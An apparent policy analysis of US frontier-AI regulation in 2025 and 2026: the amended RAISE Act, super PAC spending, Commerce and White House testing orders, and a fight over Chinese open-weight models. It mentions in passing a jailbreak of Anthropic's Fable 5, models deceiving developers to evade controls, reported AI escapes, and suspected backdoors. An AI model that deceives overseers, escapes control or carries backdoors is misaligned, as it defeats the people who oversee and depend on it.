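A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment. Hochul signed the RAISE Act this way on 19 December 2025. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, writes that the signing followed a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. The amendment replaced the June text with a new one, published by the New York State Senate, that borrows heavily from California's SB 53. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

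| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in compute | No special rule |
| Release ban for unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Developer must follow its own published framework |
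| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Internal use | Counts as deployment | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months |
| Largest penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Supervision | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers |

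These changes addressed nearly all of the startups' and open-source developers' objections. A company below the revenue threshold that trains a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the Act's fines for violations apply only to large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the Act does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. A company that fine-tunes a large open model is also not covered unless it uses more than 10^26 FLOP itself.

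The revenue test also exempts some companies that have little revenue but are otherwise large. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's startup, which is thought to be training large models without any revenue. The June text would probably have covered it. Under the final text, such a company has only the lighter duties, however dangerous its models become, until a year after its revenue passes $500 million.

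Other changes did nothing for small firms. The June text required a report when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the 2026 attack on Hugging Face under that rule, if the models involved were above the thresholds. The final definition of an incident generally requires death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Only larger developers benefited from the narrower definition, because small companies had no duty to report incidents under the June text. Cutting the fines by nine-tenths also benefited only larger developers.

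### Leading the Future and its donors

In August 2025, while Hochul was still considering the bill, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These American political committees can spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million and planned to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding back the industry. The network says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, with one national rulebook in place of state laws.

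Small companies have contributed almost nothing to Leading the Future's main super PAC, although Andreessen Horowitz says its politics defend Little Tech against the fixed costs of regulation. The firm proposes a revenue-based exemption to address those costs. According to federal election data in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), the PAC had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had each given $25 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million, so the investors supplied about two-thirds of the total and the Brockmans about one-third. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, or 0.13 percent.

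Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers January through March, lists a single contribution of $25 million. It came from A16Z Capital Management, which attributed half to each founder.

The wider network's money is harder to trace. By April the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but the main super PAC's filings account for little more than half of that. The total includes money raised by affiliated super PACs and non-profit advocacy groups. NOTUS also names the venture capitalists Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway as main donors. The network later sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure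 rules.

Supporters of AI safety rules have wealthy backers too. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Public First, a network set up to counter Leading the Future and support stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit. Carson told Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, that the group had already raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations, and rejected the suggestion that it was Anthropic's tool. But Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in who writes the rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts contributions from AI companies, executives and investors to both sides before the 2026 midterms at more than $180 million.

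### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, and promised to pursue AI regulation if elected. Leading the Future had opposed his original bill but accepted the amended one, according to Brown and colleagues. The group still made him its main target and called his views extreme.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores before the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Other counts put the spending for him at $18 million or $19 million. Much of the difference is probably money from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor who had pledged about $3.5 million. On any of these counts, the groups supporting Bores spent roughly twice as much as Leading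 the Future.

Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, 35 percent to 39 percent, with 94 percent of scanners reporting, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026).

Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not get an opponent of AI regulation in his place. Lasher had supported the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same agenda. "We win either way," Carson had said before the vote. It is also unclear whether Leading the Future's advertising decided the race, since Lasher was already the favourite and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million on his behalf.

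The campaign may also have been meant to deter other politicians from pushing AI regulation. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said that such spending is partly "sending a signal to other politicians" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The signal in this case was that a politician who pushes AI regulation without the industry will become a target. It is hard to measure whether that works, because legislators who decide not to propose a bill rarely announce it. But Public First's spending also showed that a politician who pushes regulation could expect rich allies.

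Leading the Future did poorly in the general election. The most it spent on a candidate in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. By then some of its backers had become less enthusiastic. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

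### Whether investors speak for startups

Andreessen Horowitz has a good answer to the charge that it is using small companies as cover. The revenue-based exemption it recommends would spare almost every startup and leave OpenAI and Google fully subject to the rules. New York and California both adopted an exemption of this kind. A venture capital firm also needs new companies to be able to challenge old ones, since that is how most of its investments pay off.

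But the firm also owns part of OpenAI, and its interests sometimes differ from those of a ten-person company. Lower fines for large developers help the value of its OpenAI stake but don't help startups that the law exempts. A revenue test helps heavily funded laboratories with no sales, which only investors like this firm can finance. By the time Leading the Future spent most of its money against Bores, his law no longer placed serious burdens on small firms. The case against him on behalf of startups then rested on fears of many different state laws and of what he might do in Washington.

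Founders do have that fear. At an Axios roundtable in New York on 3 June 2026, Josh Schwartz, chief executive of Phaselaw, said it was nearly impossible to comply with every privacy law that applied to a company. John Dearie, head of the Center for American Entrepreneurship, called a patchwork of standards from 50 states confusing and dangerous. Dmitri Mirakyan, co-founder of Creed, complained of attempts to use regulation to raise barriers to entry.

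The founders also raised subjects that get less attention in the investors' campaigns. Mirakyan thought the most valuable AI law would help people change careers. Mehdi Jamei of Veris AI wanted startups to get access to new frontier models before the public does, because large companies would otherwise get further ahead. This would oblige companies like OpenAI to share early access more widely, so a lobby that gets a third of its disclosed money from OpenAI's president and his wife is unlikely to make it a priority.

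A handful of founders cannot represent all startups, and the event's sponsor, the American Innovators Network, campaigns for "little tech" to have "a voice at the table". But the compliance problem Schwartz described came from privacy law. A national standard for frontier models would not solve it unless the standard also replaced state privacy laws, and a startup could want a single national privacy law without objecting to the RAISE Act.

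### Illinois and Massachusetts

Illinois went further than New York with S.B. 315, which requires independent audits. New York's final law only requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators and disclose how involved those evaluators were.

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further, requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks from their models. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal has divided the leading companies, with Anthropic on one side and Google and OpenAI on the other. This split resembles the one over Bores, and it makes it harder to argue that the largest companies jointly want state safety laws to keep startups out.

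The case for frequent evaluations is reasonable, because developers now release several models a year and a yearly audit could miss some. But three evaluations a year would cost more than one, so how Massachusetts defines a large developer is important for startups. A test based on compute spending, like the one in New York's June text, could require a company without revenue to pay for all three. A revenue test would spare that company the cost, but then nobody outside it would have to examine its models.

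## The US Commerce Department in 2025 and 2026

Six months after the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models, it was working for President Trump, who wanted fewer AI rules of any kind. The department renamed its AI safety institute and told it to argue against foreign regulation. In December 2025, Trump ordered the department to penalise US states for "onerous" AI laws. In June 2026, the government used export controls, which Commerce largely administers, to make Anthropic cut off access to its two newest models.

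### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The institute tested models by agreement with their developers and wrote voluntary guidance, but it could not compel companies to act.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He explained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would remain secure "to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published the next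 day, called this language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick's complaint about regulation was also odd because the institute had never regulated anyone.

The new centre kept most of the old one's work. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and check foreign models for backdoors. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described this as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", which is largely true of testing. By June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models to the centre, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

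The U.S. Department of Commerce wanted the centre not only to run tests but also to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Two months earlier, the US mission to the EU had objected to Europe's draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The centre's officials, whose tests might reveal a need for safety rules, were now also supposed to argue against other countries' rules. The word "unnecessary" left them some room to accept such rules, but a foreign regulator would have reason to wonder whether testing or opposing regulation came first.

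### The moratorium and the December order

Congress was considering a more direct attack on safety rules at the time. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, because Senate procedure limits what a budget bill can contain. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The ban would have blocked California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which the states' governors had not yet signed.

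In December Trump tried to get part of the same result without Congress. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said that a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" made compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". It also said that states were forcing ideological bias into models and regulating beyond their borders.

The order gave several agencies tasks, and Commerce had the two on which most of the pressure on states depended:

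| Task | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | Set up by a memo of 9 January |
| Commerce's list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Not published by 24 April |
| Commerce's notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | 11 March 2026 | "No final decision" by 30 June |
| Federal Trade Commission statement on laws that alter models' "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 | Not published by 24 April |
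| Federal Communications Commission inquiry into a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Could not fall due without the list |
| Proposal for a federal law overriding state laws | None | Published in March |

The order named only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which covers both companies that develop AI and those that use it in decisions such as hiring. The startup argument has some force against such a law, but much less against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, whose main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue.

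The order still threatened the frontier laws. Commerce's list had to include laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely heavily on disclosure. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) expected transparency requirements to be among the targets, while Morrison Foerster (2025) thought it unclear which laws Commerce would choose. The order also said that the proposed federal law should leave some state laws in place, including those on child safety and on states' own use of AI, but it did not list catastrophic risk among these exceptions.

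### The list that did not appear

At least one wiki on AI law says Commerce published its list on 11 March 2026, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that neither the list nor the broadband notice had been completed or publicly announced. Commerce did not respond to Axios' questions. The law firm Proskauer, in *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers*, also found that the department had made no evaluation public.

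Arielle Roth runs the NTIA, the Commerce agency in charge of the broadband programme. On 30 June she told a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision" on the notice, which was supposed to rely on the list, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). There is no public sign that the department has since finished the list. Colorado's law, which the order itself names, therefore remains the only one that the administration has officially singled out under the order.

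Axios suggested that the delay occurred because agencies had little time to devise policies that would survive in court. Naming a law would also have given its state something specific to challenge. Meanwhile, without needing a list of laws or a legal theory, the White House was contacting legislators in Republican states about individual AI bills it disliked.

The Justice Department's task force existed, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, but in late April companies and state legislators were still waiting to see which laws it would target. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so, as ZwillGen pointed out, state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes.

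The order proposed that the task force challenge state laws for conflicting with existing federal regulations, but there was no federal frontier regulation for SB 53 to conflict with. It also proposed arguing that the laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state, even though the law mostly affected farms elsewhere.

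Free speech is a better argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A state could answer that a frontier developer's description of its own safety tests is factual and much less political than a definition of hate speech, but the state might still lose.

States kept enacting AI laws in the meantime. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and California added two laws on independent audits in September 2026.

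### The broadband money

The money at stake came from a $42 billion programme that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. About $21 billion remained after the states had planned their networks, partly because the Trump administration had made them choose the cheapest technology. States hoped to spend these "non-deployment funds" on other things, such as emergency call systems or digital training. The December order would deny the funds to states on the list.

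The condition also faced a legal problem. Under a 1987 Supreme Court decision, Congress may attach conditions to money it gives states only if it states them clearly and they relate to the purpose of the spending. Congress had said nothing about AI when it created the programme, as Representative Doris Matsui of California told Roth at the June hearing. The order seems designed to meet the second requirement, because it instructed Commerce to explain how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband networks. Roth similarly told Matsui that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship". People do use AI over the internet, but requiring OpenAI to publish a safety plan does not make it harder to lay cable in rural areas.

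On 3 September the NTIA opened part of the remaining money to new construction. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) mentions no AI condition on that round, and the December order did not require one because it concerned only the non-deployment funds. The next day the agency indicated that more guidance on those funds was not coming soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). By the end of the month six senators, including Republicans from Maine and Louisiana, were pressing Lutnick and Roth to release it (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

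By the end of September, Commerce had apparently not excluded any state from the money because of an AI law. States without AI laws were also waiting, and Roth attributed the delay to caution about getting good results from the spending, so the AI condition may have been only part of the reason.

Some Democrats suspected that the department was already punishing their states. In June, California and Illinois were the only states whose construction plans the NTIA had not approved, and Representative Nanette Barragán of California said it was "a little hard to believe" that this was a coincidence. Roth denied treating California differently. Both states have frontier-model laws, but AI policy is not a convincing explanation, because New York has such a law too and the agency had approved its plan.

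California's $1.42 billion grant arrived on 31 August with a condition on a different subject, internet regulation. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, reports that accepting the grant would bar the state for 14 years from enforcing existing or future laws on broadband prices, reliability and net neutrality against any internet provider that received funding. California had until 1 November to accept the money, which would connect 270,000 homes and businesses.

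The December order told every federal agency to consider limiting discretionary grants to states that either had no conflicting AI law or signed a binding agreement not to enforce theirs while the grant lasted. If Commerce completed its work under the order, California could keep SB 53 on the books under such an agreement, but developers could ignore it.

### Voluntary testing before release

By May 2026 the administration was preparing an order about the danger of the models themselves. The month before, UK AISI had found some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models. Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives present, but called off the event. He told reporters, "We're leading China," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

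Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft order would have given the government 90 days to examine a model, but the final order allowed 30. The shorter period helped persuade Trump to sign, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*.

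He signed it on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. The government tests models' hacking abilities with a classified set of benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code security, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
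2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before others can exploit them.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval for developing, publishing or distributing a model. This limit particularly protects open-weight developers, because any approval requirement would have to apply before they published the weights.

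Commerce was already running a voluntary programme to test models before release when President Trump issued his AI cybersecurity order, as Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) points out. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray overlooked this CAISI programme when it called the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation" of frontier models.

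The order gave Commerce a smaller role in the new system than it had in the old one. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to design the process in consultation with Commerce. The NSA's director had to consult other agencies before deciding which models were covered, but Commerce was not one of them.

Involving the NSA made sense because its staff know more about cyberattacks than most civilian officials do. But because the threshold is classified, a company has to ask an intelligence agency whether its model is covered under this order, whereas it could calculate for itself whether it had used 10^26 FLOP. The process also dealt only with hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not have been covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

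### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive covering Claude Fable 5, which the company had released widely that week, and Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model available only to selected customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

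Export controls can apply inside the United States because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. A company that sells access over the internet usually knows a customer's payment details and perhaps their location, but neither proves citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

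In its statement, Anthropic attributes the directive to "the US government" without naming an agency. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security normally issues controls on commercial technology, and Lutnick approved a partial release on 26 June.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

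Open-source developers make the same marginal-risk argument. It depends on Anthropic's account of the evidence, and the company had a strong incentive to describe the flaw as minor because it had lost its newest products. The government may have known more than it told the company. Still, officials who interrupt a service used by many people should be able to give the developer a written reason, even a classified one.

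The case also illustrates Kapoor and colleagues' point that attackers and defenders make much the same requests. Anthropic said defenders used this level of ability every day. If the government treated every such successful request as grounds for withdrawing a model, developers would have to make their models worse at repairing software or stop releasing them. Anthropic warned that applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments." The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts.

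Like India's permission rule of March 2024, the directive came without a published standard that a developer could meet in advance. The directive was binding, though, whereas India's advisory was formally voluntary. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* described the directive as the most significant step the US government had taken to restrict access to advanced AI.

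The immediate harm to startups was probably modest, because they had had only a few days to build on Fable 5 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The precedent was more worrying. A startup's product can stop working on a Friday evening if the government objects to the model it runs on, even though the startup has no part in the dispute. The directive also gave companies outside the United States good reason to believe Mistral's sales pitch that depending on foreign models is risky.

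### The unpublished framework

Outside security experts objected to how the government handled these releases, and the government also reportedly pressured OpenAI. Engine, the startup group that had lobbied against SB 1047, wanted predictable rules. But in the summer of 2026 the threshold was classified and the Commerce Secretary could apparently decide whether a particular model became available again, which made it hard for startups to plan. In July, there was a further dispute over a possible ban on Chinese models.

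The voluntary framework ordered in June was due on 1 August and might have reduced the uncertainty, but the administration did not publish it. Some secrecy makes sense, since a public description of the NSA's tests could help developers train models to pass them, or help attackers learn which abilities worry the agency most. But the administration could tell companies how to submit a model, when to expect an answer and how to contest it without revealing anything about the tests.

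In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI was in a poor position to run any of this. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. According to *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026), his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and nobody gave a reason. The head of NIST then became acting director as well. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

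The centre also stopped making its reports public, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This was a considerable loss, because its assessments of Chinese open-weight models were among the best public evidence of what those models could do. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre was later renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

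On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Officials on each side gave an explanation that favoured their own office. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre, which makes the move sound like Lutnick's own idea.

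By November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

Officials near the president can get a dangerous model delayed more quickly than a small unit at NIST can, but an executive can also more easily call the president and have their finding overruled. Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly done something similar with the draft order in May. Publishing the test results would help guard against this by letting outsiders see when the results were ignored, but the centre had stopped publishing.

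### What moved the department

Commerce promoted American companies, controlled exports and tested models in June 2025, and it still did all three a year later, so its mandate does not explain the timing of its change. Combining these powers in one department allowed Lutnick to condemn regulation in one year and approve a model's release in the next, but it did not require him to do either.

White House decisions explain more of what happened. The December order told Commerce to act against state laws, and the June order gave most of the authority over testing to other agencies. Yet Commerce missed both of its March deadlines, which suggests that either the department had little enthusiasm for fighting the states or its lawyers saw no safe way to do it. The president's position was also unstable, since he rejected one testing order in May and signed a weaker one twelve days later.

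Events best explain the timing. The administration moved towards testing models soon after they became much better at hacking, and it stopped access to Fable 5 after learning of a way around the model's safeguards. It still disliked regulation. The June order that set up a way to examine AI developers' models also praises the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on those developers.

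The administration's opposition to state laws is also compatible with its control of releases, because in both cases it wanted federal officials to decide, with as few fixed legal duties as possible. SB 53 specifies what a developer must publish and when, and binds the state to the same text. An unpublished framework and an export directive let officials be lenient with one company and severe with another. That freedom is useful in an emergency, but it leaves startups without fixed rules to plan around and the public without assurance that officials will test the next dangerous model.

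## The July 2026 letters on open-weight models

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off access to two closed models. A month later it seemed ready to restrict open-weight models from China, and American technology companies organised against this. Nearly 200 startups wrote to the president and the Commerce Secretary, and more than 270 companies and organisations signed a broader letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed the broader letter late, and Anthropic did not sign it.

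### Kimi K3 and the reported ban

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3's success had revived earlier attempts inside the administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models.

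Since 2025, officials at the Commerce Department, the NSA and the White House had explored putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, or making American companies that host Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Under the last option, a startup that rents a Chinese model from an American host could lose access to it even without a formal ban.

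The sanctions list was the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not export to without a licence. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) says that listing Chinese developers would have effectively barred American companies from using their models. That is doubtful, because Z.ai had been on the list since January 2025 and Americans were still using its GLM models in July 2026. In June a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026).

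On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Fable 5 and of training K3 on banned Nvidia servers (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot did not immediately respond.

The timing limits how much of K3 could have come from Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in the second week of June, and the government's directive kept it offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). So Moonshot had less than three weeks to query the model before K3 appeared. That is enough time to collect examples for a final stage of training, but Moonshot must have done most of the work on such a large model earlier.

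### The startups' letters

That week the new Little Tech Association sent letters from nearly 200 companies to Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios. The signatories included the investor Y Combinator and the Swiss privacy company Proton. According to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, they accepted "targeted safeguards" but wanted "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide".

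Suhail Doshi, the founder of Particle, told reporters, without giving a count, that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die" under a ban. Some companies could have switched to American open models or paid for closed ones, though switching would have cost them money and probably reduced quality somewhat. A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation" and said officials had not seriously discussed a blanket ban.

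### How many startups use Chinese models

The most quoted figure in this debate is that 80 percent of American startups use Chinese models. Senator Cotton (2026) used it in a letter to Lutnick on 29 July, attributing it to "one report". *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), the report in question, was written for a commission that advises Congress on China and cites "a rough estimate" by one partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The News repeated the figure in *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*, but attributed it to "some estimates" and applied it to American AI startups.

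Andreessen Horowitz makes a narrower claim in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), that 80 percent of developers "building with open source tools" use Chinese ones. If a quarter of startups build on open models, for example, 80 percent of those would be only a fifth of all startups.

Spending records suggest that use of open models is growing from a low level. The payments company Ramp found that 6.1 percent of its customers that buy AI paid for model-serving platforms in July, up from 4.5 percent in January (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). These platforms offer access to open models, many of them Chinese. Ramp's customers are not all startups, and its figure excludes companies that run models on their own machines, so the share among AI startups could be much higher than 6 percent, though it is unlikely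 to be near 80 percent.

Both sides had reasons to repeat the higher number. Cotton used it as evidence of a dangerous dependence on China, and opponents of a ban could use it to argue that a ban would be ruinous.

### The letter of 24 July

Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) first appeared with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026), though Microsoft's cloud does offer OpenAI's. The letter had 77 signatories by 27 July (PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*), 235 by 2 August (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*) and more than 270 by 3 August, according to the copy on Microsoft's site (*Open Weights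 and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Later signatories included Notion, which had supported California's SB 1047.

The signatories never mention China, although the reported ban concerned only Chinese models. They argue that America needs a strong open ecosystem of its own. A supporter of restrictions could agree and see this as a reason to restrict Chinese models. Cotton wanted to bar government contractors from using them partly because this would send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives".

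### Access, competition and control

The signatories say that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. Good evidence supports this. According to Luong, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 per million tokens in January 2026 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20, though the two had the same score on a general index. Thomson Reuters has moved some document review from Anthropic's Claude to a model it adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. The legal startup Harvey built its latest model on Kimi K3.

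The weights are free to download, but running them can be expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a weight format that uses about 4 bits per parameter, so the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a startup would need at least 18 chips to load the model. Most small companies will rent K3 from a hosting company.

The second argument is that open models create competition among developers, clouds and applications. So far, open models have lowered prices more than they have taken customers. Ramp's economist found that their growth had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. This competition may also depend on the companies it undercuts. The researcher Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that if the distillation claims are true, open models are "largely hitchhiking on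 bills paid by the closed camp". If closed developers earned too little to keep investing, the open ones would have less to copy.

The third argument, customer control, had just received strong support from the government. Companies that used Fable 5 lost access to it overnight in June. No outsider can switch off a model that runs on a customer's own machines. A law firm can also use such a model to analyse confidential documents without sending them to another company.

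A customer who controls where a model runs may still not know what its developer trained it to do. Cotton warned that Chinese models may contain backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) and that audits give limited assurance. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called claims of Chinese backdoors a misconception. Neither published evidence that would settle the question. The risk is a good reason to keep these models out of weapons systems, but a weaker reason to stop a startup from using them to summarise contracts.

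### Defence and outside scrutiny

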